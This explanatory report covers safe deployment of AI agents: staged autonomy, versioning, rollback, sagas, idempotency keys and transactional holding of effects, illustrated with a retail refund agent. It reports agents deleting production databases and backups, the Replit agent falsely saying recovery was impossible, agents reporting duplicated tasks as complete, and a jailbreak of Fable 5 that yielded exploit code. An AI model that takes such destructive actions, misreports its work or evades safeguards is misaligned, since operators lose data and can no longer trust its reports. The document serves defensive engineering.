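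The retailer could then raise the traffic share to 25% with the same cap, and raise the cap later. AWS's rule is to promote agents slowly and demote them immediately. An agent moves up a tier only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for a full window of 50 actions, but it drops a tier as soon as its safety score falls below a floor or the system detects a planted instruction. Safety has its own floor so that strong results on other measures can't offset a dangerous safety score.

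This asymmetry makes sense, but the window looks far too short for promotion. At full volume, with three tool calls per request, the refund agent would complete 50 actions in about 12 minutes. AWS offers its tiers and score weights as a starting template. The retailer would do better to measure its promotion window in weeks.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in a post that New Business reprinted, says that before organisations connect an agent to real systems, they should establish who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The NCSC adds that these people need the authority and the incentive to intervene. An employee on the retailer's night shift should be able to stop the agent without permission from the manager who decided to deploy it. In AWS's design, a single deny-all policy blocks all the agent's tool calls, typically within seconds.

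### What counts as a new version

A record of good work comes from a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, memory and permission policy. If a buyer changes any of these, the system is a new version, and some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists treating prompt changes as low-risk because they involve no new code as a common mistake. Removing one sentence about the 30-day limit from the prompt could affect more refunds than a month of code changes.

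A new model can respond differently to the same prompt. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* gives an example in which an upgraded model interprets the word "escalate" differently. Support tickets begin to disappear, and nobody notices until users complain. AWS recommends a shadow run before release to check that the new model behaves as expected, and a default escalation message when the model is unsure.

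Tools can change without the buyer doing anything, particularly if another company runs them. The six agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a supplier that rewrites a description may change which tools the agent chooses. The agencies recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions.

Memory is harder to control because the agent may write to it during ordinary work. Suppose the refund agent saves a note that staff once made an exception for a loyal customer, then treats the exception as policy. Restoring last month's prompt and model might not stop the improper refunds, because the note would remain. AWS's list of settings to version includes prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries, but omits memory. The retailer should save a copy of the memory with each version, and could stop the agent from adding notes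 during the canary.

Repeating all four stages after every edit would be impractical. A corrected spelling mistake in an email template might need only automated tests, while a new model or permission should go back to shadow mode.

### Gates and automatic rollback

AWS recommends a gate between each new version and live work. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* describes the sequence:

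1. The team collects the code, prompts, settings and test cases, and runs ordinary software tests.
2. An automated evaluation gives the agent sample tasks and measures how accurately it completes them, how often it makes things up and whether it chooses the right tools. A result outside the set limits blocks the release.
3. A security scan looks for weaknesses to planted instructions and for excessive permissions.
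4. The new version goes live with a small share of traffic, and alarms watch its performance.
5. If quality falls below the limit, the system automatically restores an earlier version.

AWS suggests setting the first limits at the agent's current performance and tightening them later, because loose limits let bad versions through and strict ones block harmless improvements. Its graduated-autonomy design is stricter for hostile tests, where a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. That rule suits the refund agent, because sending one customer's address to a stranger is unacceptable even if the agent handles the other 99 requests well.

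For the live stage, AWS recommends starting at 5–10% of traffic. If something goes wrong, the system should restore a version that the team has explicitly designated as known-good, because the previous version might have gone live only an hour earlier and may be no better. AWS wants the rollback to take less than five minutes and advises teams to rehearse it every quarter.

Five minutes is a sensible target for rollback, but noticing the fault usually takes longer. If the retailer takes three days to notice, the agent has already handled 300 requests in the canary, and a fast rollback only stops it from handling more. The alarms also have to measure the right thing, because an improper refund can look like a successfully completed task and may even raise the completion score. A short program that compares each refund with the order date would catch the day-45 mistake immediately, but the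 retailer might as well run it before the payment and prevent the mistake.

AWS sells the evaluation, routing and alarm services that it recommends, and its guidance includes no figures on how often these gates catch a fault. The reasoning is sound and familiar from other software, but it doesn't establish how well the method works for agents.

### Releasing a model by audience

AI developers also stage access to their models, usually by choosing who may use them. Anthropic did this in 2026 with models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

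In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It did not plan to release that model generally, and intended to develop new safeguards and try them first on a less dangerous one. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that by early June Anthropic was expanding the programme to about 200 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

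On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. According to Anthropic, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

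Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

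*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the bypass was minor because every other model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision.

An operator can restrict a release by group only if it can tell the groups apart, which Anthropic learned after the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5. To be able to suspend refunds for one country while the rest continue, the retailer needs a way to separate those requests in place before launch. Anthropic and the government also had no agreed stop condition. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds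 of millions of users. It has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Restricting who can use a model mainly prevents misuse. The retailer learns almost nothing from this about whether Fable 5 can apply a 30-day return policy, so it still needs its own stages. A restricted release also doesn't always lead to a general one. In November 2026, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations while offering the same underlying model to the public, with more safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

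### Version pinning and changes by the vendor

Version pinning lets a buyer keep its work on one fixed version until it chooses to move to another. *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* explains how this works in AWS's service for running agents. Each update creates a new version that nobody can alter. Applications reach the agent through named endpoints. The DEFAULT endpoint always moves to the newest version, but an endpoint that the buyer creates, say PROD, stays on version 2 until somebody moves it. If the retailer sent its live refunds through DEFAULT, every update would immediately apply to all of them.

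This pin fixes the buyer's own settings, including which model the agent requests, but the vendor can still change what runs under that model's name. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A company that used Fable 5 for its coding agent in early June could therefore find Opus 4.8 handling more of the agent's requests in July, even if the company had changed nothing.

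Anthropic announced this change and notifies users when a request falls back to the other model, but an unattended agent needs a harness that records such notices. A contract may require a vendor to warn of changes, but the buyer must still test their effects. AWS recommends automated tests after model updates. Its graduated-autonomy design also mixes artificial cases with known answers into live traffic. It compares the agent's sequence of tool calls with the expected one, because the wording of the agent's replies varies anyway. If the refund agent starts failing cases it used to pass, the retailer can return it to drafts for approval while somebody investigates.

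Pinning a version doesn't help when the vendor withdraws the model. Anthropic received the order to suspend Fable 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time and disabled the model the same day. Its other models remained available, but a customer that switched its agent to one of them that evening was launching a new version at full volume, with no staged rollout. A buyer that can't tolerate an interruption should keep a second model that has already passed at least shadow mode, or enough trained staff to take over.

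### Do low-risk tasks give up most of the benefit?

The six agencies go beyond recommending a gradual rollout and state that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One objection is that this gives up most of the benefit, because the work that costs a company the most is often the work in which mistakes are expensive. AWS similarly says that limiting agents to reading data "leaves most of the agent's value unused". For example, a refund agent with read-only access could do little more than search for information, because it couldn't issue refunds.

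The agencies accept that caution has drawbacks, but they rank efficiency last for now because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. They also suggest that an organisation consider simplifying or dropping a low-value process before giving it to an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC took the same position in interim advice in August and told organisations to work out first how much autonomy a system needs.

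Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is a reasonable temporary rule, but the agencies don't explain how anyone will know when it should end. They expect buyers to judge when an agent is ready for more access, but set no comparable test for whether the field is mature enough. They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval in addition to agreement among several agents. Those controls would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. It seems best to treat the limit as a strong default.

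The loss is also smaller than the objection implies when a job includes both small and large transactions. If 85% of the retailer's refund requests were for less than $100, an agent with a $100 cap could eventually handle most of them and leave the larger ones to staff. Small refunds under a firm cap are close to the repetitive, well-defined tasks the agencies have in mind, although the agencies might still object that refunds involve money and customer records.

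Other jobs have no low-risk part where a rollout could start. If an agent maintains a company's only production database, any deletion it makes takes full effect at once. The agent can work in shadow mode, drafting commands for an engineer to approve, but the engineer then has to check every command, and the company saves much less time.

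## The case for letting agents act and undoing mistakes: rollback

A company could let an agent run database commands without an engineer approving each one, then reverse any that turn out badly. Whether this works depends on what the agent changed, who controls the system it changed, and how soon somebody notices the problem.

### Judging results instead of proposals

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, made the original case for giving AI agents an undo function. They distinguish between a person checking a proposed action before it runs ("pre-facto validation") and checking its result afterwards ("post-facto validation"). They argue that checking the result is often much easier, because code is hard to understand by reading it. For example, a developer may not foresee how a 40-line script will rearrange a folder, but will quickly notice if half the files are missing afterwards.

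Letting the agent act first is acceptable only if somebody can reverse its mistakes or the mistakes are small. Patil and colleagues therefore combine undo with "damage confinement", which limits the harm from actions that have no undo. Their example is a user who accepts that an agent may send a pizza to the wrong address but doesn't give it access to a bank account.

Their program, GoEx, offers two ways to undo a change to a database or a folder:

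- **Reversal:** a language model writes a second action that cancels the first, such as a command that deletes a newly added row. GoEx can try both actions on a small imitation of the database.
- **Versioning:** GoEx keeps the earlier state. It uses Git for files, and it leaves a database change provisional until the user accepts or rejects it.

Versioning guarantees that the old state comes back, but other users of the database may have to wait while a change is provisional. Reversal avoids the wait but relies on the model to write the right command, and a model that misinterpreted the data once may do so again. For outside services, GoEx records which reversals worked, on the principle that the model may be "wrong at most once". Even one mistake is too many if it deletes a customer's account, so developers can also supply a list of reversals they have checked themselves. Provisional changes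 delay an action's effect, and Chen and colleagues extend this idea to whole tasks.

Patil and colleagues present the claim about results as an argument, not an experimental finding, and call their advocacy "somewhat philosophical". They would rather judge a cake by tasting it than by checking its recipe, but they accept that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Their argument is persuasive for code and files, where faults are often visible. It is much less persuasive for refunds, which are more like audit reports because a wrong refund looks normal.

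### Three operations called rollback

People use the word "rollback" for operations that repair very different things.

| Operation | What it changes | Damage it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier model or prompt | How the agent handles the next request | None |
| Restoring data | Records in the buyer's own systems | Lost or altered records |
| Offsetting an effect | Money, messages and bookings in outside systems | Some of the harm, through a new action |

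If a new prompt has caused $4,800 in wrong refunds, restoring last week's prompt does not recover the money. A vendor that advertises fast rollback may mean only this operation, so a buyer should ask which of the three kinds of rollback it offers.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, similarly distinguishes between restoring an agent's internal state, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback, and undoing outside effects is the rarest kind.

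Restoring an agent's prompt leaves its memory unchanged. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system for rolling back that memory. It saves a complete version of the memory at every change and lets a user restore one by describing it in ordinary language. The retailer could use it to remove the agent's note about the loyal customer. ChronoMem does not undo effects in other systems, however, so any refunds made because of the note would remain.

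### Knight Capital restores the wrong version

Restoring earlier software can also make a failure worse. On 1 August 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The system involved no AI, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure and described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

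Knight had written new code for the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it from its servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers.

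On 1 August the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg. That function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led to about four million trades.

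Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The SEC said this "worsened the problem" but gave no separate figure for the resulting loss.

The earlier version had become unsafe because the orders had changed to suit the new code. The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose an order field called "priority" used to mean "refund without questions", and the retailer changes it to mean "send to a manager" when it introduces a new prompt. If the retailer then restores the old prompt, the agent will approve the requests that a manager should see. Even if a version worked last month, the retailer has to test it with today's orders.

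Operators should also stop the agent before trying to repair it. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped new orders before anyone understood the fault, but it would not have undone existing trades. When Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion in shares it had not meant to sell.

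### Restoring data

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. Some storage systems make snapshots quickly by saving only the parts that change afterwards. A version history keeps the earlier values of each file or record, so staff can restore one without affecting the others.

Most databases also keep a write-ahead log. The database records each change in the log before changing the data, so that after a crash it can finish or discard whatever was in progress. In point-in-time recovery, an engineer restores a snapshot, and the database replays the logged changes up to a chosen moment, such as the minute before the agent's mistake.

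Engineers use two numbers to describe a recovery plan. The recovery point is how much recent work the organisation loses, measured in time. The recovery time is how long restoring takes.

Suppose the retailer receives 100 orders an hour and takes a snapshot of its database at 2 am. At 3 pm the agent runs a command that overwrites every delivery address. Restoring a snapshot takes 60 minutes, and the database replays its log at 20 times the original speed.

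| Backup | Recovery point | Orders lost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly snapshot | 13 hours | 1,300 | 60 minutes |
| Nightly snapshot and log | 1 minute | About 2 | 99 minutes |
| Snapshot every four hours and log | 1 minute | About 2 | 63 minutes |

The log saves nearly 1,300 orders but adds 39 minutes, because the database has to replay 13 hours of changes. More frequent snapshots shorten the replay. The table leaves out the time it takes to notice the fault. Customers place new orders during that time, and a full restore would remove those too.

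These methods only work if the copies survive. Vanlightly recommends read-only backups. These would have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the backups along with the database. An agent's credentials should not let it change or delete the backups or the log.

The agent also shouldn't decide whether recovery is possible. Vanlightly describes a widely shared post by Jason Lemkin, who was using the coding service Replit when its agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly argues that an agent that misunderstands the system may do more damage if it attempts the repair, and that the means of recovery should be separate from the agent.

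### Sagas and compensating steps

The retailer cannot restore its bank's computers or a customer's inbox from a snapshot, so it has to offset effects there with new actions. A saga is a way to plan those actions. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced sagas for databases in 1987, and *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted them for groups of AI agents.

A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating step, C₁, C₂, … Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything already completed, in reverse order:

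Cⱼ₋₁, … C₂, C₁

If an agent books a train, then a hotel, and then fails to book the flight, the software cancels the hotel and then the train. Chang and Geng's system also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out what a failure affects. Without this record, an agent may lose track of an early booking during a long task and leave the customer with a hotel room in a city they can't reach.

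Compensation can leave some of the damage in place. For example, the hotel may charge a cancellation fee, or may have turned away another guest before the booking was cancelled. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that a refund for a duplicate purchase can itself fail, cost money or be incomplete. *Atomix* (2026) notes that compensation cannot unsend an email.

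A saga also needs something to trigger its compensating steps, usually a step that reports failure. When the agent refunds the coffee machine on day 45, every step succeeds, so even if the compensating steps are ready, they won't run until a person or a separate check finds the mistake.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate action that somebody would otherwise have to undo. The key is a label, such as "return-8841", that the harness attaches to a refund request. If the payment service receives the same key again, it returns the original result and moves no more money. This would have prevented the double refund that followed a late confirmation, provided the second request carried the same key.

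Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services that lost, delayed or repeated requests. When a request had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing. The models then often repeated the action, and 56% of these cases ended in a duplicate.

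Keys prevented far more duplicates than extra care did. When every service accepted them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something, so a supervisor who relies on the closing message will rarely know there is anything to undo.

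The harness should create the idempotency key, because models don't reliably reuse one. In a pilot of 17 cases in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had a model continue after its own code had failed halfway. The model tended to give the same operation a new key, which defeated the protection against running it twice.

Calculating the key from the request's contents creates the opposite problem. When Trofimov and Novikov applied this rule to recorded runs, it caught many duplicates but also flagged repeated actions that the task required. For example, a customer who returns two $40 kettles is owed two identical refunds. The retailer can avoid both problems by having the harness use the return number as the key, since that number stays the same on a retry and differs between the kettles.

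Even with a key, the retailer can't tell whether the first request succeeded. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that finding out requires a record of each intended action, written before the request goes out, and a check with the receiving service after a failure. The retailer needs to know before it compensates for anything, because if it tries to recover a refund that never went out, it will wrongly charge the customer $400.

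### Undoing one refund

Suppose the agent refunds the 45-day-old coffee machine, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. An employee finds the mistake three days later.

| Effect | Mechanism | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Order marked as refunded | Version history and a correcting entry | Any decisions based on the wrong record |
| $400 paid to the customer | Cancellation, or a new charge | Fees and staff time, or the full loss if the charge fails |
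| Email confirming the refund | A second email | The customer has read the first one |

The order record is the easiest to restore, but the employee should correct it by adding an entry such as "refunded in error, recovery pending". Vanlightly describes append-only logs in which a later entry corrects a mistake and the original stays visible. If the employee restored the record exactly, it would show no refund even though the money has gone, and the agent might issue another. Restoring the whole database would be much worse, because it would remove three days of orders to correct one field.

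Whether a refund can be reversed depends on the payment company's rules. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* explains that staff can cancel some card refunds from Stripe's dashboard for "a short window of time". After that, the retailer has to create a new charge for the same amount. Stripe's *Cancel a refund* says that software can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to do something, so an undo tool that called this function would fail on an ordinary card refund. Three days later, the retailer would probably need a new charge, which the customer or the customer's bank may refuse. A small refund could easily be worth less than the staff time and customer annoyance involved in recovering it.

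The retailer can only correct the email by sending another. The customer may already have spent the $400 on a new machine, and will reasonably ask why the retailer confirmed the refund. If the agent had included another customer's address, a correction would not remove it from the reader's memory or inbox.

Confining damage matters most for the last two effects. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers declare in advance how reversible each tool's actions are. The retailer could then let the agent edit order records freely while keeping the cap on payments and restricting what the agent can put in an email.

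### Agents that roll back their own work

Coding agents mostly change files, which are much easier to restore than payments. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a sandbox that treats each risky command as a small transaction:

1. A filter immediately runs commands that it recognises as low-risk and blocks those it recognises as destructive.
2. Before any other command, the sandbox copies the project folder.
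3. The command runs. If it ends with an error code, the sandbox restores the copy. If it ends normally, the sandbox discards the copy.

In Yan's tests, the sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands and restored the folder after all 20 failures. With a 250 MB project, installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times give an increase of about 39%. Most of the delay comes from copying the folder, so copying a 10 GB project at the same rate would add more than a minute to each such command. Storage with built-in snapshots could be much faster.

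The weakness is in step 3, because an error code shows that a command couldn't finish, not that it did harm. If a script deletes the wrong customer file and ends normally, the sandbox keeps the deletion and discards the copy. The file moves in the Gemini CLI case apparently ended without an error too, so this design would probably not have saved the files. Keeping each copy for a few days would help but would take more storage. Yan also acknowledges that restoring files cannot take back a request sent to an outside service, which needs a compensating action.

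*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back to an earlier step. The system saves the agent's conversation and project files at each step, and the agent can take back a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with this system and 62.2% without it.

The same experiment offers a rough test of Patil and colleagues' claim. When a second model reviewed each action beforehand, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the tasks. But the reviewer was small, with about 4 billion parameters, and the experiment measured completed tasks, not harm. The result is good evidence for undo in coding work but weak evidence against a capable reviewer. The tests also gave the agent unusually clear warnings. Whenever it submitted unsatisfactory work, an automated checker described the first requirement it had failed, but the refund agent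 has no such checker.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues replace the agent's own judgement with a regular review. A reviewer, which uses the same model as the agent, examines the work at varying intervals or when the agent asks for help. If the reviewer decides to go back, the system looks for the latest saved step without the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible, and restores the environment and the conversation to that step.

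The agent keeps a separate memory of how the environment works, what it tried and why the attempt failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation, because the rollback may have changed it. In a simulated house, for instance, the agent may remember which drawer contains a key but must not assume it is still holding the key.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. The models' average success rates were 47.00%, 69.43% and 76.54%, which were 3.09, 6.57 and 3.04 percentage points higher than with the best competing method for each model. They also measured what each part of the method contributed, using one model, DeepSeek-V3, on the science tasks.

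| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 67.89% |
| Rollback only | 69.37% |
| Memory of the failure only | 70.48% |
| Rollback and memory | 76.75% |

Rollback by itself added only about 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. An agent that returns to an earlier step without knowing what went wrong is likely to make the same mistake again. If it knows what went wrong but doesn't roll back, it still has to work in the environment it damaged.

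*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. One agent keeps a list of the actions taken and uses a measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to reverse them. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), STRATUS's repairs succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as those of earlier agents on two benchmarks. A company that runs its own servers often has such a measure of severity already, but the retailer would have to build one.

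Rewinding an agent that handles payments can cause it to pay twice. Zhuang and colleagues restore only the project files and the conversation, so effects on outside services remain. If the refund agent pays $400 and then returns to a step before the payment, its conversation no longer contains the refund, and it may pay again. The note it carries back might mention the payment, but the retailer shouldn't depend on that. The harness should keep its record of payments outside anything the agent can rewind, and attach the original idempotency key if the agent requests the refund again.

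## The case for holding effects back until the whole task is checked

If the harness had held the $400 refund and the confirmation email until the agent finished, the retailer could have checked both against the order date and discarded them, with nothing to undo. In 2026 several research groups built software that collects the effects of a whole task, checks them together, and only then releases them.

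### What sandboxes and undo leave open

Chen and colleagues point out that a sandbox controls what a program can touch while it runs, but not which of its results should leave the sandbox. In one of their test cases, a cleanup command does harm by deleting an unusually large number of files, but the sandbox allows each deletion because the files are all in the permitted folder.

Rolling back an action can't reverse what other people have already done in response to it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier has already responded to the offer, and the agent's owner can't reverse that response.

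They also give an example of effects that need to be judged together. An agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time to save a few seconds. Both bookings succeed, and the total is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Each booking is within budget on its own, so a check would have to consider both before either went through to catch the overspend in time.

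### Cordon: a shadow copy and an outbox

Cordon, which Chen and colleagues described in June 2026, sits between the agent and its tools. Take their example of an agent whose outage summary may carry a secret key into the team's chat. Cordon handles the task like this:

1. The agent asks to read the logs. Cordon opens a transaction, which is a record that ties together everything the agent does for this task. It runs the read and registers the result as containing a secret.
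2. The agent summarises the failures. Cordon records that the summary derives from the logs. The key may no longer appear word for word, but the link to it remains.
3. The agent writes a note about how to fix the fault. Cordon saves the note in shadow state, a private copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, and nobody else can.
4. The agent sends the chat message. Cordon puts it in an outbox instead, along with its destination and the results it derives from.
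5. Cordon checks the whole task. It follows the chain from log to summary to message and finds material derived from a secret on its way to a channel that has no authority to receive it.
6. Cordon aborts the transaction and discards both the note and the message. If the check had passed, it would have copied the note into the real workspace and sent the message.

Cordon can also refer the decision to a person. An approval covers only one action and one destination, for a limited time.

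Cordon records where each result came from because a filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would miss a summary that rewords or encodes it. A strict rule would presumably also block a harmless summary of the same logs, such as "the payment server ran out of memory at 3 pm", unless somebody had authorised the channel.

Before releasing anything, Cordon records what it is about to change and send. After a crash, it uses this list to finish or reverse the local changes. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

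### Cordon's 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. Each contained a step that broke the rules, and an agent with no protection carried out that step in all 45. The researchers also imitated nine existing kinds of defence, including sandbox policies, output filters and monitors that review the record afterwards, and tried each against five kinds of risk. These defences stopped 14 of the 45 cases in time, detected five only after the effect had committed, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in time.

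The mechanism evidently works as designed, but the comparison probably makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, and the risks are ones that Cordon's rules cover, such as mass deletions and messages derived from secrets. The figure of 14 is also for defences used alone, and a buyer who combined a sandbox, an output filter and limits on each tool would probably stop more.

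Because all 45 workflows were risky, they can't show how often Cordon would block harmless work. The researchers also ran subsets of two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks. On one, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On the other, it completed all of them either way.

With every request approved automatically in the tests, the 45 workflows produced 45 approval requests, and the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. An employee would take longer to approve each one. Still, one request per task is far fewer than the dozens that lead to approval fatigue.

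### Atomix: deciding which effects can wait

Atomix, from February 2026, holds back only some effects. The developer who connects a tool assigns its effects to a class, which determines when the tool runs.

- **Reversible** effects happen immediately, and Atomix compensates for them if the task fails.
- **Bufferable** effects, such as writing a local file, can wait without causing trouble, so Atomix carries them out at commit.
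- **Irreversible** effects, such as emails and transfers, also wait until commit. Meanwhile the agent receives a notice that the action is in a queue.

The refund agent's actions might fall into these classes as follows.

| Action | Class | During the task | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as refunded | Reversible | The record changes | The change stands | Atomix restores the old value |
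| Save a case note to a local file | Bufferable | The note waits | Atomix writes the note | Atomix discards the note |
| Refund $400 | Irreversible | The request waits | The payment service receives the request | The money never moves |
| Email the customer | Irreversible | The email waits | The email goes out | The customer never sees it |

A developer could easily put the payment in the wrong class, because Atomix has an optional class for payment services that accept idempotency keys, and it runs those payments immediately. The key would prevent a double refund but not the refund on day 45, so the retailer should hold the payment. The change to the order record is reversible, so other staff can see it before the task commits. An employee might then tell the customer that the refund is complete while Atomix is still holding it.

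### Sealing a transaction and waiting for earlier work

A whole task can't be checked while the agent is still adding to it, so the software that coordinates the agents seals the transaction once every tool call has returned. If another read or effect arrives after that, Atomix rejects it and aborts the transaction.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Suppose a customer sends one email asking for a refund on the coffee machine and another asking for a replacement, and a different agent handles each email. Both agents read the order, find neither a refund nor a replacement on it, and prepare to grant the request. If both transactions went through, the customer would get the money and a new machine.

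Atomix numbers transactions in time order, say 7 for the refund and 8 for the replacement. It also keeps a marker called a frontier for each resource, such as this order. The coordinating software moves the order's frontier to 8 only when every transaction numbered below 8 that touches the order has finished. A transaction *T* with number *e(T)* may commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e(T)* for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change.

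The replacement therefore waits until the refund has committed or aborted. If the refund commits, the order changes, and the version the second agent read is out of date. Atomix then aborts the replacement and retries it, and the agent now reads an order that already shows the refund. Agents working on other orders don't have to wait.

When a transaction aborts, Atomix discards the effects it was holding and compensates for the reversible effects already carried out, in reverse order, as a saga does. It flags any compensation that fails so that staff can deal with it.

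### Tests with deliberate faults

*Atomix* reports a test on 30 customer-service tasks from an existing retail benchmark, in which the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail. A task counted as clean only if it succeeded and left no duplicates or unfinished effects. Atomix completed 17 of the 30 tasks cleanly (57%), while six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7% cleanly. The seventh, checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state of the workflow and reruns it from there, completed 16 cleanly (53%), so the test is no evidence that Atomix recovers better than checkpoint replay.

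The researchers also chose the faults and built simplified versions of the competing methods. The pattern of faults greatly affected the results. In another run, where faults came in bursts of three and affected about 12% of calls, Atomix completed 20 of 30 tasks and an agent with no protection completed 18. Real outages often come in bursts, so the large gap in the main test may exaggerate the everyday benefit.

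The same researchers got a clearer result from an email test. They ran 500 tasks that should have ended without an email, 100 for each of five causes such as a failed tool or a timeout, and counted the emails sent anyway.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

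All 500 valid emails in a parallel test went out, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything. A result of zero failures in 500 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%. Two other methods also sent no invalid emails after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool, about 30 lines for one and 50 for the other, compared with 17 for Atomix. The protection comes from holding the email, which all three methods can do, and Atomix's main advantage is that it takes less code to set up.

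### Kairos and the proposal for agentic transactions

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds effects at the edge of a microVM instead of at the tool call. The system, released in October, keeps file changes in a separate layer and routes network requests through a proxy. It releases effects that the operator's policy allows and refuses those that a rule forbids. It holds uncertain effects for a second AI model or a person to decide on later, while the agent carries on.

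Delaying a change can provide evidence about whether it is harmful. Suppose a setup guide tells the agent to install a Git hook. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. If the hook then runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and the second model has good reason to discard the hook.

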